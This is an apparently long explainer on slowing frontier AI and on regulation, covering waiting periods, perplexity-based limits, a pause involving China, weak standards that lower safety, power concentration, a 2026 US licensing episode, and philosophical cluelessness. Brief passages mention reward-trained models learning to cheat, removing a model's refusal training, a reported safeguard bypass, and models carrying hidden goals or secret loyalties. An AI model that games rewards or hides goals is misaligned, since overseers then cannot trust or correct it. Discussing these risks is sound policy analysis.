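Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85, although the driver needs to stop.

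Lifland is less dismissive. Lifland's group predicts that if Anthropic kept to the 14 days while AI takes over AI research, this would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay the two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. These are medians of very wide ranges. Waiting periods probably slow progress more than a single training delay does, because they recur with each new model and keep the best available researcher, which may soon be the model itself, from working on its successor.

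Limits on using AI models also create an overhang, since a company would have a powerful idle model that it could start using at any time. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), three members of the same nonprofit point out that almost every way of slowing AI has this problem. For example, companies that move chips away from capabilities research can move them back.

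Their answer to the overhang argument is that a slowdown is harmful only if the faster progress that follows does more damage than the extra time does good. The jump may also never come, because the limits might last or governments might lift them gradually. In the example of the ban that ends after year 5, a rule allowing one new level a year after that would delay level 4 until year 8, four years later than without any ban. Researchers could also study every level on the way.

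This is a good answer to the claim that an overhang makes pausing pointless, but a weak pause would still be dangerous. Gradual lifting works only if companies keep following the rule when each can see how much it would gain by breaking it, and Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that a company that broke the rule could catch up very quickly. Unused discoveries can also leak to developers who never agreed to the limits.

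The value of the extra time depends on when the pause happens, because some safety research needs capable models. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason, but he considers current models a "gold mine" for this research and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the case for accepting an overhang is much stronger than it was in 2023.

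### Limits on one measure

*People must remain in control of the future* (2026), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The education writer Stephen Downes, in a short 2026 commentary with the same title, thought this amounted to having no limits, because the limits can move.

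Setting a limit requires a measure, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed one a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The model reads a text in small pieces, usually words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If it gave the piece that actually came next a probability of *p*, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

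Pachocki argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large amount of data, and that other training methods mostly harness that intelligence. He published measurements for OpenAI's models, and the evaluation group METR analyzed them. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast. The measure therefore detects a real change of pace, unless the small test set has distorted the trend, as some people suspect.

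Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool and wants to collaborate on shared measures. But he points out that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit based on perplexity would give companies an incentive to do more reinforcement learning.

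Companies could also game such a limit. In an example from Larsen and colleagues, a company trains a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives every Z in the test a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it appears incapable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. It might also be unclear what counts as cheating. A company could have ordinary reasons to change how it divides text into pieces, or to train a model to predict several pieces at once, and either change may make its perplexity no longer comparable. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps briefly retrain a model to find out what it can do.

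Developers could shift toward reinforcement learning without cheating on a perplexity limit. Perplexity is measured before this later stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a general measure of capability and GPT-4o only 127, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differed little in pretraining, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

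A limit is weaker if it moves progress elsewhere, but it backfires only if the progress it adds is more dangerous in total than the progress it prevents. Suppose a company plans ten units of progress, six from pretraining and four from reinforcement learning. With pretraining capped, it gets seven units from reinforcement learning and none from pretraining. Total progress falls because the company had presumably already picked the mix that works best. If both kinds of progress are equally risky per unit, the limit has helped. It makes things worse only if a unit of progress from reinforcement learning is more than twice as risky as one from pretraining. It might be, since rewarding a model for results can teach it to cheat, but nobody has estimated the ratio.

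Lorica describes a second problem that Anthropic raised: companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. This is the overhang argument again. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit developing new pretraining methods as well as the training itself. They think reinforcement learning alone may already be enough to turn an existing model into an AI that does AI research as well as the best people. They think such an AI could probably then build smarter ones despite the limit.

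They still support the proposal, because they see its gaps as reasons to add further limits rather than to have none. Their main worry is that a perplexity limit could take the place of something better, but they think the benefit of having any real standard, which developers could later extend, probably outweighs this risk. That is a political judgment, since a weak rule can be a first step or can let everyone claim that the problem has been dealt with.

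### A pause that includes China

Amodei still rejects a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits. Lifland argues for one, and thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, since researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so slowing down only in America can't be enough. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

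Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, going as slowly as it could without losing the race while looking for ways to slow China down. This plan is better than an unconditional pause because it risks only part of the US lead. If that lead were 6 to 12 months, a three-month pause for negotiations would use up between a quarter and a half of it.

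Amodei's own figures also support seeking an agreement. He wants an extra year or two for alignment research, but thinks the US lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Using up that lead wouldn't provide all the extra time, so the United States would have to lengthen it, persuade China to slow down, or both. Amodei proposes talks with China alongside continued chip export controls, so he and Lifland disagree more about how much depends on cooperation than about whether it would help.

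If every serious competitor paused, the careful developer would stay in front, as in the last row of the table of pauses. If one competitor secretly kept going, the result would be closer to the row above, which has a 19% chance of catastrophe. Verification therefore matters as much as the promise to pause. Amodei says the key step in checking such commitments is giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic has already let some in. China would have to accept something comparable.

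An agreement that covered only large training runs would be easier to verify, because those runs need a great many chips in one or a few places. But research could continue, so new methods would accumulate and an overhang would build up even if nobody cheated. Covering research as well would reduce the overhang, but violations would be much harder to detect, because a few people with a modest number of chips can work on new methods almost anywhere.

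## Regulation that weakens safety or concentrates power

Agreements to slow AI down eventually need laws, and officials to enforce them. A badly designed law can make AI products less safe by changing which company does the safety work. A law that prevents accidents may still leave a few companies or officials with more power than anyone should have.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

For many AI products, one company trains a general-purpose model and another adapts it to a particular use, such as medical screening. Lawmakers worried about medical screening may want to regulate only the second company, which sells the screening product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game-theoretic model to show how this could backfire.

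The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer of the general-purpose model, for the specialist that adapts it, or for both. The two companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. The developer builds the model, and the specialist can make it safer but not less safe. If either company drops out, neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, safety is the product's only feature. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds, so each additional unit costs more than the one before.

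Suppose the companies share the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625, or about 0.19, in profit.

The regulator now requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the developer can stop doing any safety work, knowing that the specialist must do all of it or leave the market. The specialist does it and makes a profit of only 0.005. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product ends up slightly less safe. Without the rule, stopping would have cut the developer's profit to 0.125, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25 to the safety level.

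The same formulas give the results of other standards:

| Standard | Safety the developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.38 on the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
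| 0.5 on the developer, 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A standard of 0.38 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety by almost a quarter. A standard below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer then makes more money by working on safety as before.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, however the two companies split the revenue, as long as each gets some, there is a weak standard on the specialist that lowers safety. In one of their examples, the companies learn that the standard is 0.49 and then choose the split that maximizes their combined profit. The developer gets about 88% of the revenue and does half of the safety work, the specialist breaks even, and safety still falls to 0.49.

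Standards on both companies work much better. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. They couldn't have achieved this with a promise alone. If the developer had added 0.5 hoping the specialist would do the same, the specialist would have earned more by stopping at 0.75. The developer would have foreseen this and done less. Regulation lets each company rely on the other, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for it.

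The table also shows that a strict standard on the specialist alone can be as effective as standards on both companies. But the specialist then makes no profit, so any unexpected cost would drive it out of business. Safety falls only when the standard is below the level the companies would have reached anyway.

Laufer and colleagues also study a version in which customers pay for performance as well as safety. In this version, standards on both companies can raise performance as well as safety if safety work makes performance cheaper to improve. If safety work makes performance more expensive to improve, companies under a safety standard invest less in performance. In about 50,000 simulated games, the harmful standards were again those that fell mostly on the specialist and were set just below the level of safety reached without regulation.

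A regulator that knows how safe products already are can avoid the problem by requiring them to be safer. This is harder in a field that changes quickly, because a standard that is strict when lawmakers write it may be below normal practice a few years later.

The game also assumes that customers pay for safety. That is plausible for a medical tool that might give wrong answers, but less so for a model that might help someone attack strangers. If nobody pays for protection against a catastrophe, companies may do little voluntary work on it, so a weak rule would have little of that work to displace. The result is therefore more worrying for ordinary product safety than for the largest risks.

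Specialists may also be unable to make up for whatever the developer leaves out. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that companies adapting a model may lack the access or information to find its dangers. The original developer can't foresee every modification. For example, a specialist might undo a model's training to refuse questions about chemical weapons. Williams and colleagues recommend that rules for the original developers cover the risks of later modifications, and that governments prepare narrower rules for specialists who can still make a model unacceptably dangerous.

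### How safety rules can concentrate power

Complying with a rule often costs large and small companies about the same amount. If tests and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with $40 million spends 50%. Williams and colleagues note that regulation can burden smaller companies disproportionately for reasons like this. The effect on AI depends on which companies a rule covers, since any company that can afford to train a leading model can probably afford to test it.

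Licensing goes further by requiring a company to get permission before it releases a model. A large company can wait out a delay that would bankrupt a small one, and it can afford experts to advise the government on what the tests should be. This may lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Companies that already have licenses gain from rules that keep others out, even if the people who wrote the rules cared only about safety.

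Some people concerned about AI catastrophe see a small number of companies as an advantage. Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, explained why in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Two companies can coordinate more easily than ten, which matters if racing makes them careless, and a regulator can watch two more easily. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of racing teams, adding teams usually increased the risk of disaster, which gives this view some support.

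Toner objects that if the plan works, a very small group will control an extremely powerful technology, and she thinks such groups have usually treated everyone else badly. She doesn't conclude that everyone should be free to build whatever they like. She described her position as more pessimistic, since both dangers may be serious and neither concentrating AI nor spreading it as widely as possible is likely to solve them.

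Toner draws on Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies*, which contrasts societies that learn by trial and error with ones that try to prevent every problem and become more authoritarian in the process. Toner thinks people who believe control by a few is necessary should be alarmed by their own conclusion. She thinks they should be able to explain what evidence justifies it, what limits the few would face, and how power would spread out again afterwards.

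The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that later administrations will inevitably use a well-intentioned regulatory choke point as a political tool. Holden Karnofsky similarly argued, in the remarks collected in *Quotes*, that a company unsure what to do may sensibly keep its options open, but giving a government more options isn't neutral, because nobody knows who will hold office later or what they will want.

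Karnofsky also thinks that almost anything that touches AI policy either centralizes or decentralizes power, and so has a high chance of doing harm. Even technical research can shift power, since lawmakers' choices depend partly on how solvable the technical problems look. This is a reason to consider how every policy affects power, though the effect may often be tiny. A law that lets a president forbid a model affects the balance of power far more than one that requires companies to publish their safety tests.

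### A break-even point

Whether it is worth trading one of these risks for the other depends on the initial risk of losing control of AI, and the threshold can be calculated. Suppose a licensing policy removes a fifth of that risk but adds one percentage point to the risk of lasting tyranny. Assume for now that the two outcomes are equally bad.

| Risk of losing control without the policy | Risk removed | Tyranny risk added | Change in total risk |
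|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 1 point | −9 points |
| 10% | 2 points | 1 point | −1 point |
| 5% | 1 point | 1 point | 0 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 1 point | +0.8 points |
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 1 point | +0.98 points |

The policy helps if the original risk is above 5%. That threshold is well within the 0.1% to 50% range of informed estimates described by Toner's interviewer, Rob Wiblin. More generally, if a policy removes a fraction *f* of the original risk and adds *t* percentage points of tyranny risk, it breaks even when the original risk is *t*/*f*.

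The break-even point also depends on guesses about how much tyranny risk the policy adds and how bad tyranny would be compared with losing control. If the policy added three points of tyranny risk, the break-even point would be 15%. If it added one point but tyranny were half as bad as losing control, perhaps because people might eventually overthrow it, the break-even point would be 2.5%. Some people doubt that rule by AI would be worse than rule by humans, which would push the break-even point up. Someone who puts the original risk at 10% could therefore favor or oppose the policy depending on judgments at least as hard to make as the risk estimate itself.

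Policymakers can sometimes reach a decision even when experts disagree. An official who considers the 50% and 0.1% estimates equally credible could average them to get about 25%, well above the threshold. High estimates have the most influence on such an average, because a very low estimate can pull it down only so far. The same applies to estimates of tyranny risk. If some equally credible experts thought the policy would add 20 percentage points to that risk and others thought it would add one, the average would be 10.5 points and the break-even risk would be 52.5%. An official who considers the most worried experts on only one of the two risks will get a misleading answer.

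### Licensing without a license

Events in the United States in 2026 show how quickly a government can gain control over AI releases. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order under which companies could give the government early access to their most capable models. According to the legal journal Just Security, he had pulled a draft in May, hours before its signing ceremony, over concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and added a clause ruling out any mandate.

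The legal publication Lawfare reports that OpenAI promised to comply with the executive order and Anthropic called it an important step, before anyone had written the framework's terms. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury and two security agencies would decide which models to cover, using a classified test of the models' hacking abilities.

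Ten days after the order, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to deny access to foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. It could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the models returned the next day.

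People disagree about the motive for the export controls. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the company's response to concerns about vulnerabilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision entirely arbitrary. Officials apparently acted after Amazon reported a way around the model's safeguards, not after a formal test against an agreed threshold. Because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

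By contrast, OpenAI previewed its next release, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request, after telling the government who they were. The administration reportedly approved a wide release on July 8. Adam Conner describes this sequence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the Center for American Progress, a think tank that often criticizes the administration. He argues that a voluntary program stops being voluntary when companies see the government punish one of them.

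Conner gives hypothetical examples of how a president could abuse this power. The government could secretly approve one political party as a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, and refuse the other. It could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

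By October, the administration still hadn't published its framework. Conner (2026) again called the arrangement de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare. It was still unclear which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

This is good evidence that officials can gain a great deal of discretion within weeks, but weaker evidence that safety laws would give it to them, because Congress had passed no such law. The administration used export controls, which, Transformer notes, were meant for something else. Just Security argued that the order couldn't lawfully have created mandatory licensing without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. That may be right, but a request is much harder to challenge in court than a refusal to grant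 a license, especially once a company has agreed to the request.

A law could therefore have both expanded and limited the government's power. Conner wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. If American courts treat AI models or their output as protected speech, a licensing law may also need clear standards and quick decisions to survive in court. These protections help only if officials use the legal process instead of making informal requests.

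### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject keeping powerful AI in few hands. They regard AI as a "normal technology", a tool that will spread gradually and that people can keep under control. They think attempts to stop dangerous abilities from spreading will fail as those abilities become cheaper to reproduce. In the meantime, they argue, such attempts would make society more fragile, because a flaw in one of the few permitted models could affect everyone who depends on it.

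Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm, and it doesn't require officials to decide who may build a model. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't reveal whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would put more of the defense elsewhere, such as in email filters and the security of the accounts that criminals target. They would also have governments support incident reporting, protect whistleblowers and help defenders use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do.

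Toner told 80,000 Hours that much of the disagreement is about whether AI will remain a tool. If it does, AI systems won't have goals of their own and the chance of losing control to them is close to zero. The licensing policy in the example would then be harmful, though people could still use AI to seize power. If AI becomes more than a tool, we may not be able to recover from a bad enough failure, and relying on resilience alone would be a gamble.

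The same arithmetic can compare licensing with resilience measures. Suppose resilience measures remove a twentieth of the risk of losing control and add nothing to the risk of tyranny. They would then help at every level of risk. But someone who puts the risk of losing control at 50% would expect them to reduce total risk by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 9 for licensing. If a government could do only one, licensing would be better whenever the original risk of losing control was above about 7%. Resilience is less likely to backfire, but people who are very worried about losing control have a reason to want more than resilience alone.

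Governments can usually address both the risk of AI developing unintended goals and the risk of people using AI to seize power, and some measures reduce both at once. Wiblin gave the example of inspecting models for hidden goals, which might reveal either a goal the model picked up by accident in training or a secret loyalty somebody put there to help them seize power. Toner favors requiring companies to disclose more, hiring technical experts into government and paying for research into how AI systems work. She acknowledges that these are partial measures, but thinks people in AI safety are too quick to reject anything that isn't a complete solution.

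### What happens without regulation

AI may concentrate power even without regulation, so warnings that regulation concentrates power are often misleading about the baseline. Toner expects this concentration mainly because of cost. If progress keeps requiring larger and more expensive collections of chips, only very rich companies and governments will be able to build the best models.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that power could become far more concentrated if AI systems replace most workers. Most people would lose much of their economic and political influence, and the few who control the systems could end up making all the important decisions. In another 80,000 Hours interview, the researcher Rose Hadshar discussed a scenario in which one company's AI rapidly improves until its executives dominate the United States and then the world. The interviewer admitted that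 such stories can start to sound like science fiction.

A milder version of this problem already exists. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that if the best scientists can work at the frontier only by joining a handful of secretive companies, they need permission from a few private individuals to take part. Government licensing could add another gatekeeper, but the existing ones would remain even without it.

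The *t* in the break-even formula is therefore the difference between tyranny risk with the policy and without it, and it can be negative. If an unregulated market carries a 6% risk of lasting tyranny and a law would reduce it to 4%, the law helps even if it does nothing about loss of control. Antitrust law and taxes on AI companies are the traditional tools for reducing tyranny risk. Toner thinks they could disperse power but wouldn't make dangerous systems safer, so they can't replace safety rules.

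Lawmakers can also design a safety rule to limit how much it concentrates power. They can exempt small companies, publish the criteria for approval, set a deadline for each decision and make the law expire unless they renew it. Each measure has drawbacks. Published criteria are easier to game, a short deadline may force officials to approve a model they don't understand, and an expiry date gives companies an incentive to wait for the law to lapse.

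Exempting small companies may reduce safety less than it seems to. In Laufer and colleagues' game, safety fell when the regulator left out the developer, usually the larger company. A standard of 0.5 on the developer alone raised safety from 0.5 to 0.75 and increased the specialist's profit. So a rule for the few companies that train the most powerful models could protect the public without burdening the many small ones that adapt them, as long as those small companies can't easily undo the protections. If they can, the government has to extend the rule to them or let developers restrict what anyone may do with their models, which again gives the largest companies more power.

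## Why long-run effects may leave us clueless

The backfire mechanisms described so far operate over the next few years or decades. But an act keeps having effects for as long as there are people, and nobody can predict most of them. If the distant effects are much larger than the near ones, we may have almost no idea whether an act does good overall, even with an excellent forecast of its near effects. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using everyday acts and gifts to charity as examples.

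### Lenman's bandit

James Lenman's "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) uses the problem to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Derek Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* retells Lenman's main example. Around 100 BC, a bandit named Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany. He kills everyone except a pregnant woman named Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Hitler would never have existed if Richard had killed her.

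Angie isn't a special case. A family tree going back 100 generations has 2^100 places in its earliest generation, vastly more than the number of people alive at the time, so the same people must each fill many places. Shiller concludes that most people of that era with any descendants in the 20th century were ancestors of Hitler. Killing or sparing almost any of them would have changed who was alive 2,000 years later.

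Much smaller acts have similar effects. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays or speeds up many other people's journeys. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilizes the egg. The different child then does different things, which affect who else is conceived.

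MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture handout *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) summarizes Lenman's argument against consequentialism. The foreseeable consequences of an act are a tiny part of its actual consequences, so if actual consequences determine what is right, it is almost impossible to know whether any important act is right. That includes Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust, which also changed who was born afterwards. But everyone knows that this decision was wrong, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism must be false.

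Greaves points out that the problem also affects non-consequentialists, because any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences and so requires some way to judge which are better.

### Whether the effects last

Greaves finds it implausible that the effects of an act fade over time, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. The good and bad effects would also cancel out only partially. Suppose every later effect is worth +1 or −1, with equal probability and independently of the others. After 100 effects, the total will be about 8 away from zero on average, and after 10,000 it will be about 80 away. This typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects, so it eventually outweighs the benefit of helping one person across a road.

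Shiller defends a version of the idea that effects fade, assuming that some events are genuinely random. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle doesn't change the probability of drawing any particular card afterwards. Random events in the centuries between Angie and Hitler may have shuffled history in the same way. Sparing Angie made it possible for Hitler himself to be born, but it may not have changed the probability that someone like him would come to power.

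According to this reply, ordinary acts don't have large lasting effects, but that depends on how much real randomness there is, which physicists and philosophers haven't settled. The reply also works only for effects that later events can erase. Human extinction would be permanent, just as shuffling a deck can't bring back a card that someone has removed.

Alan Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that there is no fact about everything that would have happened if you had acted differently. He thinks this is a worse problem for Lenman's opponents than ignorance. Suppose you helped the old lady instead of going to the pub. To compare the two acts by their actual results, you need a fact about everything that would have happened if you had gone. But that depends on exactly when you would have arrived, which children people would have conceived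 as a result, and how countless chance events would have turned out. One solution he considers is to judge acts by the probabilities of their consequences.

### Simple cases

Greaves accepts that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually turn out better than another, but she denies that this prevents us from comparing the acts' expected value.

Helping the old lady might somehow lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. Not helping her might too, and for any story about how the first could happen, there is an equally plausible story about the second. If each choice has a one in a trillion chance of producing the dictator, he makes no difference to which choice has the higher expected value, however many people he would kill. The unforeseeable effects cancel exactly in expectation, though almost certainly not in fact, so the better choice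 depends only on the benefit to the old lady. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, under which we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the principle because it can lead to contradictions. Suppose you know only that someone will pick a book with a cover of a single color. The probability of red is 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if they are red and nine other colors. The principle gives no reason to prefer either list.

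Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted principle. We need some form of it to give a coin we know nothing about a 50% chance of landing heads, and researchers analyzing medical trials often make a similar assumption about how likely a treatment was to work before the trial. She admits nobody knows exactly how to state the right restrictions, but argues that it would be absurd to be 90% confident, without any evidence, that helping old ladies leads to more dictators than not helping them.

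Lenman also objects that an expected value of zero means something very different when we know an act will have no important effects than when we know its effects will be huge but have no idea what they are. A blog post that shares his title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that these situations do differ but don't call for different choices. Suppose the gods give you a magic box and tell you that opening it will either cause or prevent a future holocaust. You should be much more anxious about this box than about an empty one, and you should badly want more information. But if you can't get any, you still have no reason to prefer opening it to leaving it closed.

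The post also rejects Lenman's assumption that a moral theory must be able to guide us. If we can't know how to make things go better, that is bad luck, but it doesn't show that making things go better is unimportant. This defends consequentialism as a theory but doesn't much help anyone decide what to do.

### Complex cases

In other cases the unknown effects don't cancel, even in expectation. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of another, there are also reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.

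Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. When she was writing, the standard estimate of its effectiveness counted only the deaths it prevented among children under five. But saving children also affects the size of the population. The children may grow up and have children of their own, while parents who expect more of their children to survive may choose to have fewer. If the population grows, that might be good or bad. Foreign charities could also weaken the pressure on governments to provide decent health care.

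Any of these effects could be larger than the benefit to the children, and nobody knows whether their total is good or bad. The principle of indifference doesn't help, because having inconclusive arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few doesn't make the two possibilities equally likely. The arguments on each side involve different evidence about different things, such as damage to nature and the rate of invention.

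Yim (2019) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails. The old lady might tell her grandchildren about the kind stranger, which might make them more likely as adults to give to charities like the Against Malaria Foundation. Helping her would then have all the uncertain effects of donating bed nets. There is no equally plausible story in which refusing to help her inspires the grandchildren to give.

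This is a good objection to treating any whole act as a simple case, but the distinction still applies to an act's individual effects. The few seconds' delay to other people's journeys has no predictable tendency to do good or harm, so its effects cancel in expectation. An example of kindness might have such a tendency, in which case its effects may not cancel. If Yim is right that almost every act has some effects of this second kind, complex cluelessness is much more common than the example of the old lady suggests.

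Greaves also thinks this kind of cluelessness is common. Governments face it when deciding whether to go to war or raise taxes, and individuals when choosing a career or deciding whether to have children. Yet most people make these choices without feeling paralyzed, and we would worry about someone who couldn't make them. Greaves concludes that either donors who feel clueless about charity are overreacting, or her three conditions don't fully explain what troubles them.

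### Sets of probabilities

Someone could respond to a complex case by simply choosing a probability for each possibility and calculating the expected value. Greaves thinks this may be correct in the end, but it seems to hide something. If the evidence doesn't favor 0.45 over 0.55, choosing either of them looks arbitrary. She therefore explores imprecise credences, which represent a person's degree of belief by a set of probabilities instead of a single number. (Even this assumes that people can describe the possible outcomes, which they can't do if they suffer from unawareness, meaning that they have no conception, or only a coarse one, of many of them.)

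Suppose an act has a value of 10 if some hypothesis is true and −10 if it is false. If the probability of the hypothesis is *p*, the expected value is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. If the evidence supports every value of *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 equally well, the expected value ranges from −2 to +2.

| Probability of the hypothesis | Expected value | With a certain bonus of +1 | With a certain bonus of +3 |
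|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| 0.6 | +2 | +3 | +5 |

As with Project B when its chance of success was somewhere between 45% and 55%, a guaranteed benefit of +1 doesn't settle whether to act.

A large enough short-run benefit can settle the question, as the last column shows. In *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that some short-run benefits are so large that we should pursue them even if our long-run estimates vary enormously. He also thought that we have some idea of the major consequences of our acts, and that even a slight idea would weaken Lenman's argument. For someone with imprecise credences, the wider the range of long-run estimates, the larger the short-run benefit has to be.

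### Choosing between two charities

People with imprecise credences have a set of probability functions, each assigning probabilities to all the possibilities, and they need a rule for choosing between options. Under the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative has higher expected value under every function in the set. In the example, the rule permits both acting and not acting, with or without the bonus of +1. With the bonus of +3, it requires acting.

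*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) applies this rule to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for critically ill children. In 2013, thousands of people in San Francisco cheered as Miles Scott, a five-year-old who had been treated for leukemia, pretended to fight crime as "Batkid". Donors covered the city's costs of about $105,000. A typical wish costs about $7,500, while GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500.

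The philosopher Peter Singer thinks the choice is easy, since saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen replies that this is true only if everything else is equal. He also adds evidence to Greaves's doubts about population. Many studies find that when fewer children die, parents have correspondingly fewer children, but others find that births fall by less than deaths. The studies use different methods with different weaknesses, so it is hard to draw a firm conclusion. A larger population would put more strain on the environment but might also produce more inventions.

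Any of these changes could slightly affect the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites a calculation by Bostrom in which reducing that risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, because so many people could live in the future. On those figures, a donation that saved one child but raised the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 10 quadrillion would do more harm than good, and nobody can estimate the effects of bed nets that precisely.

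Mogensen's argument has four premises:

1. Long-run effects account for nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two charities.
2. The evidence about those effects is too weak to justify precise probabilities.
3. The set of reasonable probability functions is wide enough to include at least one that favors Make-A-Wish.
4. The maximality rule is correct.

It follows that a donor who cares only about doing the most good doesn't have to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to Make-A-Wish, prefer Make-A-Wish, or regard the two as equally good.

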